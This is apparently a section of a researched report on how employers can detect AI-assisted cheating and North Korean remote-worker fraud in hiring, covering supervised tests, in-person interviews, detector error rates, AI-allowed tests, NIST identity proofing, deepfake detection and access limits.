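| A shift towards the pattern and team scores at the ICPC finals, for 444 contestants | Among those who started after AI tools appeared, a larger shift went with slightly higher scores, about 0.16 more problems solved on an average of 4.8 | Only 67 contestants had started that late, and team-mates share a score |

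Yao's explanation is that some learners use AI to get more out of their practice, while others let it do the practice for them. The two groups look alike on an open website, but only the first learns enough to get through qualifying rounds without AI. If so, the contests would separate real skill from AI-dependent practice.

That explanation fits all three results, but each result is fragile. The difference between finalists and other users was barely statistically significant, and Yao calls it suggestive. Finalists also train with coaches and team-mates, which could weaken the link between practice style and progress even without any screening. The study includes no direct observations of AI use.

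Randomised experiments support the underlying idea more firmly. Yao cites one by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher practice marks and then 17% lower marks on an exam without AI. Anyone who saw only the practice marks would have misjudged what the students knew.

Supervised tests therefore seem to measure skill again, at least for people learning a subject where AI could do the work for them. Yao expects the same of bar and medical exams, though candidates can retake those and prepare for the specific test. As a security check, the contest rules would stop a hostile applicant who depends on a chatbot, but not a programmer whom North Korea had trained since secondary school.

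### The return of the interview in person

ACCA and LSAC have moved most of their exams back to test centres. For an employer, the closest equivalent is an in-person interview. The consulting firm Korn Ferry says hiring staff have been adding them, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

Published surveys don't seem to count in-person interviews separately, so it is unclear how widely employers have returned to them. In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 57% of recruiters had added another human interview because of the surge in AI-driven applications. In Britain and Ireland, Kitson reports, 49% of the employers who had changed their hiring process had added one. But a human interview can be a video call, and the survey misses employers who moved an existing interview from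 video to an office.

Meeting candidates in person takes time that employers say they don't have. *Human Resources Director* cites Greenhouse's figures that the average American job takes 62 days to fill and that only three in 100 applications lead to an interview. Candidates have to travel and take days off work, which is hardest for those with young children, a disability or a home far from the office. Employers can limit these burdens by meeting only the finalists.

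A meeting at that late stage would also improve security the most. The North Korean team that Nisos uncovered received 76 job offers. If every employer had required an in-person meeting before making an offer, the team would have needed at least 76 visits by somebody who matched the false applicant's documents and could answer questions about the work. Operatives abroad can't make those visits, and a stand-in who knows programming costs more than one who only has to appear on camera.

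Most of the protection from an in-person interview comes from requiring the candidate to show up, so even an easy interview would provide it. Harder questions mainly help employers choose a good worker and rule out stand-ins who know nothing about the job. The interview doesn't deter a skilled operative who already lives in the right country, because that person has no need to cheat and no reason to avoid meeting the employer.

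### Detecting AI help

Detection is attractive because it leaves the test unchanged and requires no travel. The simplest version looks for AI-written text in applications, but UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that 74% of candidates in the United States and 78% in Europe now use AI tools in their job search.

Suppose that 74% of honest applicants and all hostile ones write with AI, and that an employer has a perfect detector of AI writing. Among 1,000 applicants, 10 of them hostile, the detector would flag all 10 and 733 honest ones. The hostile share of the flagged group would be 1.3%, compared with 1% of all applicants. The employer would learn almost nothing about an applicant's intent from a flag, and not much about their skill.

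Detecting live assistance in an interview should be more useful, provided the employer has banned it, because a correct flag then means the candidate broke a rule. Measured error rates for such detection are hard to find, and most of the available evidence is people's confidence in their own judgement. In *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 computing teachers and 24 people who hire software engineers. They found that 30% of the teachers thought they could often or always detect AI-written code reliably, and 27% of the hiring staff (about six people) were very or extremely confident that their interviews could distinguish genuine skill from AI-assisted work. One of the hiring staff suspected that some material was generated but said "it's hard to prove".

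Employers' reports of cheating show the same uncertainty. In 2025 Greenhouse surveyed more than 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries. HR Dive reports that 91% of the American hiring managers had caught or suspected candidates using AI to misrepresent themselves, while Fortune (2025) reports that 65% had caught someone. If both figures count the same behaviour, about a quarter of the managers suspected candidates but never caught one.

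An employer can work out how accurate a detector has to be before rejecting the people it flags. Let c be the share of candidates who cheat, d the share of cheats it catches, and f the share of honest candidates it wrongly flags. It flags more cheats than honest people only if

f < c × d ÷ (1 − c)

If 10% of candidates cheat and a detector catches half of them, its false positive rate must be below about 5.6% for most flagged candidates to be cheaters. If 1% of applicants are hostile and the detector catches 90% of them, the rate must be below about 0.9% for most flagged applicants to be hostile. False positives also add up over several rounds. An honest candidate who has four interviews, each with an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, has an 11% chance of at least one.

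Employers suspect they already make many such mistakes. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 90% of employers in the five countries believed they had turned away real candidates because an application seemed fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often screened out legitimate candidates for that reason. The 34% is more worrying, because a single mistake puts an employer in the 90%. Both figures reflect employers' impressions, and Greenhouse sells AI interviews as a remedy. Still, recruiters seem uneasy about screening in general. Axios (2026) reports that only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

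Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. This wastes their effort and makes detection harder, because honest applicants are now changing their CVs to avoid being flagged, just as cheats do.

A hostile group has more reason to adapt, and more chances to practise, than a nervous graduate. Okta suspects that North Korean facilitators have studied recruiters' software to learn which applications it rates highly, and a team could test its wording against a detector in the same way. Detectors will mostly catch careless people, some of them hostile. A flag is a better reason to ask another question than to reject someone.

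### Asking candidates to explain their work

Many teachers already ask that extra question. Of the educators whom Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed, 84% had introduced oral exams or interviews or were using them more, and none were using them less. Fewer, 66%, had increased supervised work in class. They were responding to students handing in work they didn't understand, which 89% of the teachers had noticed or believed was happening. Most were relaxed about the tools themselves, and 71% would accept AI-written code from a student who fully understood it.

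Some of the hiring staff had reached the same view, and two said that explaining one's own work is "hard to fake, even with AI assistance". The survey can't test that claim because it recorded what people changed, not whether the changes worked. It also included only 24 hiring staff, and the researchers found many participants through their own networks.

Some North Korean operators have read out ChatGPT's answers, and such an answer may be enough to explain a piece of code on a video call. Live explanation therefore depends on keeping devices away from the candidate. It works best in person, or on a call where the employer can be fairly sure that nobody is helping.

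People find it hard to explain code they don't understand without help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. The questions revealed gaps in understanding that weren't visible in the finished code.

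That study predates ChatGPT, though, so its students had not handed in chatbot answers. Some may have copied from a friend or tinkered until the program ran. A poor explanation is therefore good evidence that a candidate doesn't understand the work, but weak evidence of cheating. An employer testing for skill can act on a poor explanation without accusing anyone.

Follow-up questions also differ between candidates, which is a weakness because structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones, and a free conversation about each person's project is closer to the unstructured kind. An interviewer can recover some of the structure by planning the same kinds of question for everyone, such as why they chose their approach, what would make it fail, and how it would have to change if the customer doubled the amount of data. The interviewer can then mark the answers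 against a fixed scale.

The staff time needed depends on how many applicants get this treatment. The large British graduate recruiters in ISE's survey received about 11,600 applications each. Giving every applicant 15 minutes would take 2,900 hours, more than a year of one person's work. If an employer talks to only three in every 100 applicants, and two staff members spend half an hour with each, the total is about 350 hours.

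Greenhouse argues that AI interviewers can close this gap by talking to every applicant. In its survey, 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year, according to Human Resources Director. Some applicants object to these interviews. Axios reports that 38% of American candidates have walked away from a job because it involved an AI interview, while Kitson reports that 8% of job seekers in Britain and Ireland would refuse one. The security objection is stronger, because the AI system in Lakhiwal's study did not mark down exaggeration.

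Having candidates explain their work live to a human interviewer, with no devices, could disrupt fraud that divides the job between people. The North Korean group that McKenzie followed relied on callers to talk and developers to do the technical work. A caller alone in a room could not explain the developer's code, and the developer might not speak well enough to replace the caller. The group would need one person with both skills, and the scarcity of such people used to protect employers. An intelligence service that can recruit such a person would not be affected.

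### Tests that allow AI

Some employers have stopped trying to keep AI out of interviews. Half of the hiring staff surveyed by Mahmoud and colleagues let candidates use it in technical interviews, mostly because employees will use it on the job. Several ask candidates to share their screens so they can watch how the candidates instruct the AI and whether they check its output.

This approach is realistic, but the AI may do the whole task, and then the employer learns nothing about the person. Peh and colleagues have worked out how to measure that danger. They define a task's AI floor as the chance that somebody passes by the best effortless method, such as pasting the task into the AI and sending back the reply. If F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, and c is the floor, then

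chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

With no floor, a weak candidate with an F of 0.2 passes 20% of the time and a strong one with an F of 0.8 passes 80% of the time. With a floor of 0.5, they pass 60% and 90% of the time, so the test separates them much less well. The employer can make up for the lost information by adding tasks, and Peh and colleagues calculate how many are needed.

| AI floor | Tasks needed to match ten tasks with no floor | Failed AI-only attempts needed to show that the floor is no higher |
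|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 5 |

The last column is possible because a test designer can measure the floor before any candidate sees the task, by having the AI attempt it alone many times. If the AI fails 29 out of 29 attempts, the designer can be 95% confident that the floor is below 0.10. One teacher in the survey already does a rough version of this, running each assignment through an AI tool and keeping only those the tool can't solve.

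Peh and colleagues tried the method in October 2026 while designing a commercial test at the Straits Institute for Applied AI. In about 700 simulated attempts, the AI handled most of the usual ways of making a task harder. It noticed two conflicting figures in the materials ten times out of ten, got a multi-step calculation right every time, and corrected all the errors in a draft when it had the source. When a task relied on the AI making a telltale mistake, small changes could make that mistake less common. Adding six facts to one task's materials cut the rate of the mistake from nine in ten attempts to four in ten.

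One proposed repair is to split the test in two. Candidates first complete a piece of work with AI assistance. The system then locks the work, switches off the AI and asks short questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it describes the candidate's work correctly, even if the work is wrong, because the marker has already penalised the error in the first part. The two parts separately measure the quality of the work and whether candidates know what they submitted.

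The tests relied heavily on the AI-off part. In ten of the first 16 tasks, the work alone seemed enough to defeat simple copying. Five depended entirely on the questions, and one had to run without AI. When the team tried smarter methods that also took no effort, such as passing each new message straight to the AI, only three of the ten still worked in every condition.

In a later trial, the team graded 155 simulated candidates who had copied the AI's output. One reached the passing standard, 85 produced work that was correct and safe but only copied, and 69 did worse. The result is encouraging, but no real person took part, the copiers used the simplest method, and the team had revised the tasks against the same AI model. The team also hasn't shown that high scorers do better in their jobs. A new model could raise the score that copying earns on any task that depends on the old model's mistakes,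 which is how Anthropic's take-home test kept failing.

Switching off the AI on the test screen doesn't stop candidates from using AI on their phones. They would have to answer the questions under supervision, so an employer using this kind of test would still have to pay for a room or a trustworthy proctor, though perhaps for only 20 minutes instead of four hours.

A test that allows AI may be worse at keeping out hostile people than the old kind, even if it measures skill perfectly. It requires less technical knowledge, so an operative needs less training to pass. North Korean workers also use chatbots all day to do several jobs at once, so they are unusually well practised at what such a test measures.

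The test offers some protection against careless insiders. In the Straits Institute's design, a candidate who pastes restricted data into an unapproved tool fails the task, however good the rest of the work is. Ordinary coding exercises didn't check for that, and an honest employee who leaks customer records through a chatbot can do as much damage as a thief. But a hostile applicant knows the test is marked and can follow the data rules until the employer provides a login.

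## Can identity checks and limits on access take over the security work?

A repaired skill test still measures only ability. Employers can also check who an applicant is and limit what a new worker can reach, and neither measure depends on how hard the test is. Identity checks stop many people who use forged or stolen papers, but not an applicant who pays a real person to go through the check. Limits on access reduce the damage hostile workers can do, however they were hired, but cause some inconvenience for honest new staff.

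### How identity proofing works

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for identity proofing, which form one volume of the standard SP 800-63. NIST wrote them for federal agencies and for companies that set up online accounts, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily.

The checker first collects documents and details, such as a name, a date of birth and a government number, until they identify a single person. In the next step, validation, the checker examines the documents for signs of forgery and compares the details with a reliable source, such as the state office that issues driver's licences. The last step, verification, links the documents to the applicant. The checker might compare the applicant's face with the photograph on a document, or post a code to a confirmed address and ask the applicant to return it.

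After a successful check, the checker must send a notice to a confirmed address explaining how to object. People whose identities an impostor has used may first learn about it from that notice.

NIST grades identity evidence partly by how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how hard the document is to copy. A phone or bank account can count as fair, a driver's licence as strong, and a passport with a digitally signed chip as superior. Its three assurance levels combine these grades with different ways of verifying the applicant.

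| Level | Evidence | How the checker verifies the applicant | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of any grade | Any approved method, such as a code sent to the applicant's phone | Remotely or on site |
| 2 | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Face comparison, a posted code, or a login to an existing secure account, covering every piece if the check is remote | Remotely or on site |
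| 3 | Same as level 2 | Comparison of the face or another physical feature, and the checker keeps a sample such as a fingerprint | On site, with a trained agent in the room or on a video kiosk |

A recruiter who asks a candidate to hold a licence up to the webcam has done a weak version of the last two steps, because the recruiter can't feel the card and hasn't checked it with the issuing office. NIST requires organisations that run identity checks to train their agents and reassess them every year. It doesn't accept answers to personal questions, such as a past address, as proof of identity, though a checker may use them as a clue to fraud.

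### How often do document and face checks fail?

NIST's limits allow some mistakes. Document-checking software may accept up to one in ten fakes and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. Face-matching software may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. Remote liveness checks must let through fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts.

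If an employer used software that only just met these limits, and the errors were independent, an impostor with a fake document would pass both the document check and the liveness check about 0.7% of the time. An honest applicant would fail the document check or the face comparison about 11% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since a group that can forge a licence well is likely to be good at getting past the other checks too.

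Some commercial products fall short of even these limits. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested identity-checking software at a laboratory in Maryland against minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each kind of check. The table draws on three reports by the trade publication Biometric Update: *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

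| What the software had to decide | Products tested | Products that met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an identity document was genuine | 7 | 1 |
| Whether a selfie matched the photograph on a document | 16 | 10 |
| Whether a live person was present, without asking them to do anything | 12 | 1 |
| Whether a live person was present, after asking them to do something | 6 | At least 1 |

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that face matching did best in a test with 1,632 volunteers. Document checks were the weak point. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. Microblink, whose product did best, reports that it accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. The genuine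 documents came only from Maryland and California, so the results may not hold for foreign passports.

The best passive liveness product, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One product that asked users to do something caught every attack but rejected about 6% of real users.

These liveness tests covered fakes that an impostor shows to a real camera, but not forged video fed into the connection. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote check, including a live call with a trained agent, is somewhat vulnerable to forged video.

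### Can anyone spot a generated face on a live call?

The experiment closest to a video interview, reported in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), tested software. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves and 12 in which a program replaced their face with someone else's as they moved. In each session they sat still for two seconds and then followed a random series of instructions, such as turning their head or smiling.

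The detection system missed 2.8% of the face-swap sessions (two out of 72) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones (four out of 36). The instructions helped the underlying detector, which scored 0.88 while people sat still and 0.99 while they moved, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of real from fake.

With 72 attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The volunteers all came from the same broad ethnic group. The researchers also left out sessions that ran out of time, so the figures omit some people who would have failed.

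Even at the measured rates, the system would suit a late stage of hiring better than an early one. If 1,000 people apply and ten of them use swapped faces, it would flag about ten impostors and 110 honest people. If the employer ran it only on 20 honest finalists, it would wrongly flag about two, and the employer could ask them to visit an office.

Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) also tried to detect deepfakes, using software that tracks where people look during a two-person video call. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, they report 82% accuracy on their own recordings. An employer would want much higher accuracy before rejecting anyone.

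People are generally worse than the best software at spotting fakes, at least in recorded material. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of still images and finds that untrained people tended to perform close to chance on high-quality fakes. *DF26* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 56 studies that found the same for generated video.

Some experiments are more encouraging. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants caught 72% of the fake videos and accepted 79% of the real ones. They were equally confident in their judgments of fake and real videos, although they misjudged the fakes more often. An interviewer with the same error rates would suspect about one honest candidate in five.

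Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, reports that 70% of people did not correctly identify all the videos in its test. That figure depends heavily on how many videos they saw. Someone who judges each video correctly 80% of the time gets five in a row right only about a third of the time.

None of the experiments with people tested them in a live conversation. An interviewer can ask the candidate to move and may see them on several calls, which should help, but is also busy judging the answers. The FBI suggests asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, or to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about where they are. These requests are free, but Firc and colleagues advise retesting them as face-swap programs change, which few recruiters can do.

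### In-person checks, fingerprints and digital identity

Face-swap software doesn't work in person, so the FBI advises employers to require in-person fingerprinting or drug tests where possible. At NIST's highest level, the agent who checks the applicant's documents and takes their fingerprint also gives them the device they will log in with. If the handover happens later, the agent compares the fingerprints again. This ties the login to the person who was checked, whereas an employer that mails a laptop to a new worker doesn't know who receives it.

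An employer with no office near the applicant can ask a notary to check the applicant's identity papers in person. But the notary hasn't seen the person who attended the interviews, so unless the employer supplies a picture from those calls, the notary can confirm only that the visitor matches the papers.

Fingerprints link a check to one person, but they can identify a stranger only if that person's prints are already on file, so a criminal-records search finds nothing on a newcomer without a record. Searching an organisation's own workers can reveal one person enrolled under two names, which would help a staffing agency that places thousands of people. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 such searches and requires a human to review a match before anyone loses an enrolment over it. At that rate, an agency that searched 20,000 new workers could have 20 false matches to resolve.

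Digital identity documents could remove much of the forgery problem. The issuing government adds a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the issuer can produce, so the employer doesn't have to judge a photograph of a plastic card. European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds such documents, by the end of 2026. That deadline is only weeks away, so it is too early to know how wallets affect fraudulent hiring.

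A wallet also lets honest applicants prove their name and date of birth without scanning a passport for every employer. NIST accepts a wallet as superior evidence if the holder unlocks it during the check. Unlocking it proves that somebody has the phone and can unlock it, so an employer still has to compare faces to find out who is holding it.

New Zealand's government runs an online identity check that compares a live selfie with a stored picture. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that the check rejected 0.7% of attempts in a trial with 148 volunteers, with no significant difference between groups. That is about one failure among 148 people, so the trial was too small to rule out modest differences.

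### A real person can pass for somebody else's benefit

All these checks test whether the applicant is who they claim to be. If a fraud team pays an American to apply under their own name, that person passes. The documents are genuine, the face matches, and a live person is present. The FBI has already found people giving fingerprints and verifying identities on behalf of North Korean workers.

Better checks can therefore change how people cheat without reducing the number who get in. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 hostile applicants use forged or stolen identities and 30 hire a real person. A check that catches 90% of the first group and none of the second stops 63 people. If the employer raises the 90% rate to 99% and half of the 70 respond by hiring a real person instead, the check stops only about 35.

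This example leaves out the teams that give up. Stand-ins want money and are easy to find afterwards because their names are real. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, by Fisch, Junck and colleagues, reports that federal prosecutors have charged more than 40 people over remote-worker schemes. In May 2026 the Justice Department announced 18-month sentences for two Americans who had hosted laptops at home. A strict identity check is still worth having because it forces a fraud team to involve someone investigators can trace and punish.

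Some interviewers try to test loyalty directly. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) mentions asking candidates to call Kim Jong Un a pig. A worker under the North Korean government's control may well refuse, but a hired American has no reason to.

Repeating the check is more promising. The FBI advises employers to capture images of candidates and compare them with the person who appears in later meetings, because one person sometimes passes the interview and another does the work. A stand-in who appears once costs a fraud team little, but one who must be available for unannounced checks every week is close to being a second employee. Repeated checks still can't detect a stand-in who attends every call while somebody else writes the code.

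### Limiting what a new worker can reach

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task needs. It doesn't depend on judging the applicant correctly. If access limits cut the loss from each hostile hire by 80%, they protect the employer as much as a check that turns away 80% of hostile hires. They also limit the damage from employees who turn against the company years later, whom no entry check could identify.

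An employer can't withhold everything a thief would want, because a programmer has to see the code they are changing and a payroll clerk has to see salaries. But a programmer who fixes the company's website doesn't need the customer database or the code for other products.

Staged access applies the same idea over time. The FBI tells employers not to give a new worker access to any system until the background check is complete. Fisch and colleagues suggest keeping access provisional until the employer has fully verified the worker's identity. The employer could then add access as the worker completes tasks and colleagues review them. A patient operative can wait, but teams that hold several short-lived jobs make their profit in the first weeks or months of each, so the delay costs them money. Honest new workers also lose time, and their colleagues have to do the tasks they can't.

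Handing over equipment gives the employer another chance to check the worker's identity. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) suggest delivering laptops only to verified addresses where the recipient must show photo identification, or having the new worker collect the machine from a team member. Collecting it in person is harder for a fraudulent team that uses someone else to host its laptops, because the host must resemble the person on the video calls. Fisch and colleagues add that during setup the worker should read out the laptop's serial number and confirm that the machine is in front of them.

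Once the laptop is running, its location can show that a worker is lying. Fisch and colleagues list several warning signs, such as a machine that connects from somewhere other than the worker's stated home, or several workers who connect from one address. A location in the right country proves little, because laptop farms exist to put the machine there. A shared address is a better sign, but each employer sees only its own machines. An employer with several of the 90 laptops that Christina Chapman kept in one house could have noticed. Now that teams keep a few laptops in each of many homes, each machine in a home may belong to a different company, and only an internet provider, a security company or the police could see the pattern.

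Employers can also watch for several people using one account. Signs include a login that stays active for days, two devices in use at once, and work whose quality swings sharply from week to week. Any of these can have an innocent cause, such as a worker who never logs out or a new parent short of sleep, so they justify a video call with the worker but not dismissal.

### Which fraudulent workers did these controls catch?

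Many of the best-documented cases came to light in other ways. Nisos exposed a team because the team applied to a company that investigates this fraud, and Anthropic and Recorded Future found operators through evidence that employers never see.

Monitoring after hiring caught others. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist online attacks, announced that it had hired a North Korean worker who had passed video interviews and a background check. Soon after the worker's laptop arrived, somebody started loading malicious software onto it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and security staff cut the laptop off that evening. New workers there began with restricted access, and the company said it lost no data. In 2025 Amazon found a fraudulent worker, hired through a contractor, because keystrokes from the worker's laptop took suspiciously long to reach its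 systems.

Both companies have unusually capable security staff, and the KnowBe4 worker behaved recklessly. Monitoring has much less to detect when a careful operative does the job and collects a salary.

Staney (2026), in *Candidate Fraud Isn't a Screening Problem*, cites a survey of 500 American human resources executives by HYPR, a security company. The executives reported catching 3% of fake hires on the first day and taking four days or more to find nearly two-thirds of them. On average, fake hires spent 5.73 days inside the company's network before they were caught. The true average is probably much higher, because the survey leaves out fake hires who were never found, and some North Korean workers have kept jobs far longer than a week. Restricting access for only the first week would therefore protect an employer less than the survey suggests.

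### What the law expects of employers

American sanctions rules forbid paying a worker who acts for North Korea, and an employer can face penalties even if it was deceived. Welling and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe this as strict liability, meaning the government doesn't have to prove that the company knew.

So far the threat is mostly theoretical. Fisch and colleagues of the law firm Skadden write that neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office had brought a case against a company that hired such workers unknowingly, and that prosecutors treat these companies as victims. They add that a company could still face criminal exposure if its weak compliance programme led to the hire. Both firms sell advice on these risks and so have reason to stress them, but under strict liability officials decide whether to bring a case, and they could change their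 approach.

Once an employer discovers the fraud, a final pay cheque could be a knowing payment to a sanctioned person, but state law may require the employer to pay wages it owes by a deadline. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice before any further payment, and consider blocking the money or holding it in escrow with a third party until the question is settled. They also warn that fraudulent workers may present an extortion demand as a request for severance pay.

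The employer may also have to notify customers if the worker could see their personal data. It should expect the team to apply again, because the dismissed worker now knows which skills the company needs and how it interviews. Companies that use outside contractors face the same risks with less control, since the contractor chose the worker.

### Privacy, discrimination and people without papers

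The easiest way to act on these warnings is to question applicants who look or sound foreign, which is illegal in the United States. As Welling and colleagues explain, federal law bans employment decisions based on race or national origin, and immigration law bans discrimination by citizenship status. American employers must check that new workers have the right to work and record the check on Form I-9. They may not demand more documents than the rules require, and they must accept those that look valid.

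An employer that wants stronger identity proofing therefore has to make it a separate step for everyone in the same kind of role. Welling and colleagues advise basing decisions on facts such as mismatched documents, odd delivery requests and unauthorised remote-control software, and recording the reason for each decision.

Singling out foreign-looking applicants would also be poor security. Suppose 100 of 990 honest applicants look East Asian to the interviewer, and six of ten hostile applicants hire an American who doesn't look East Asian to take the calls. If the interviewer demands extra proof only from people who look East Asian, 100 honest applicants will have to provide it and at least six of the ten hostile ones won't.

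Identity-check software can discriminate without anyone intending it. NIST requires that no group defined by age, sex or skin tone have a face-matching error rate more than 25% worse than the overall rate. For example, if the software fails to recognise 0.6% of all users, it may fail to recognise at most 0.75% of any group. Paravision, which sells a liveness check that doesn't ask users to move, says the Homeland Security test found higher error rates among older users in some products that do.

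Identity proofing also creates records that criminals want. A company that scans every applicant's passport holds the kind of material that identity brokers sell, mostly from people it will never hire. Temoshok and colleagues require informed consent for collecting fingerprints or face data, a published deletion policy, and a review of privacy risks before a checker introduces any fraud check. An employer can reduce the danger by asking only finalists for documents.

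Asking for identity papers late in hiring also protects applicants from fake employers. NIST gives the example of a person who hands identity papers to an attacker posing as a potential employer. If real companies routinely demand a passport scan with the first application, job seekers have little reason to be suspicious when a criminal does the same.

Some honest people can't pass a strict check. NIST's examples of people who may need help include those who are homeless or have no bank account, victims of identity theft, people displaced by a disaster, and disabled people. For the lower two levels, NIST recommends using trusted referees, who are trained staff able to weigh unusual evidence and make exceptions. It also recommends letting someone who knows the applicant vouch for them.

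North Korean operatives also vouch for each other's job applications. NIST requires anyone who vouches for an applicant to pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's. The person vouching can still lie, but investigators would know whom to question. An employer that doesn't accept vouching keeps out a few more impostors, but it also excludes people who lost their documents in, for example, a flood.

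### Should security staff take over from human resources?

The case for moving this work to security staff is that they can see what happens after the offer. They control logins, know where each laptop is, and expect some people to lie. Recruiters have to fill posts quickly and may never see a login record. Staney, who writes about recruitment, argues that most new fraud tools examine CVs and interviews, although the damage starts after the offer, "at a handoff nobody owns". Staney cites a survey of 3,000 hiring managers in which 63% said their efforts against fraud focus on the period before hiring, and 6% said they focus on the period after.

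The main argument against the move is that nearly everyone under suspicion will be honest. Recruiters and employment lawyers know which questions are illegal and what a fair process looks like, and security staff may not. Applicants would also find it hard to challenge a rejection based on a security team's private risk score. *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026), a commentary on foreign intelligence services that exploit recruitment, also warns federal agencies to recognise the danger without making it harder to hire the people they need.

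The magazine *Human Resources Director* says HR must take responsibility for the problem, while The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) says fraud is forcing HR and security to work together. The second view is more convincing, partly because dividing the work makes corruption harder. Temoshok and colleagues note that collusion is possible whenever staff take part in identity checks, as happened at the British test centres. If recruiters approve the person and security staff open the account, a bribed recruiter can't admit anyone alone.

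When departments share the work, each can also assume the other has done the check. One remedy is to have one person approve each new worker's first login, only after confirming that the background check has cleared, the face on the calls matches the documents, and the right person has the laptop. A company without a security team could give that job to the new worker's manager, who is also most likely to notice if someone else turns up to do the work.
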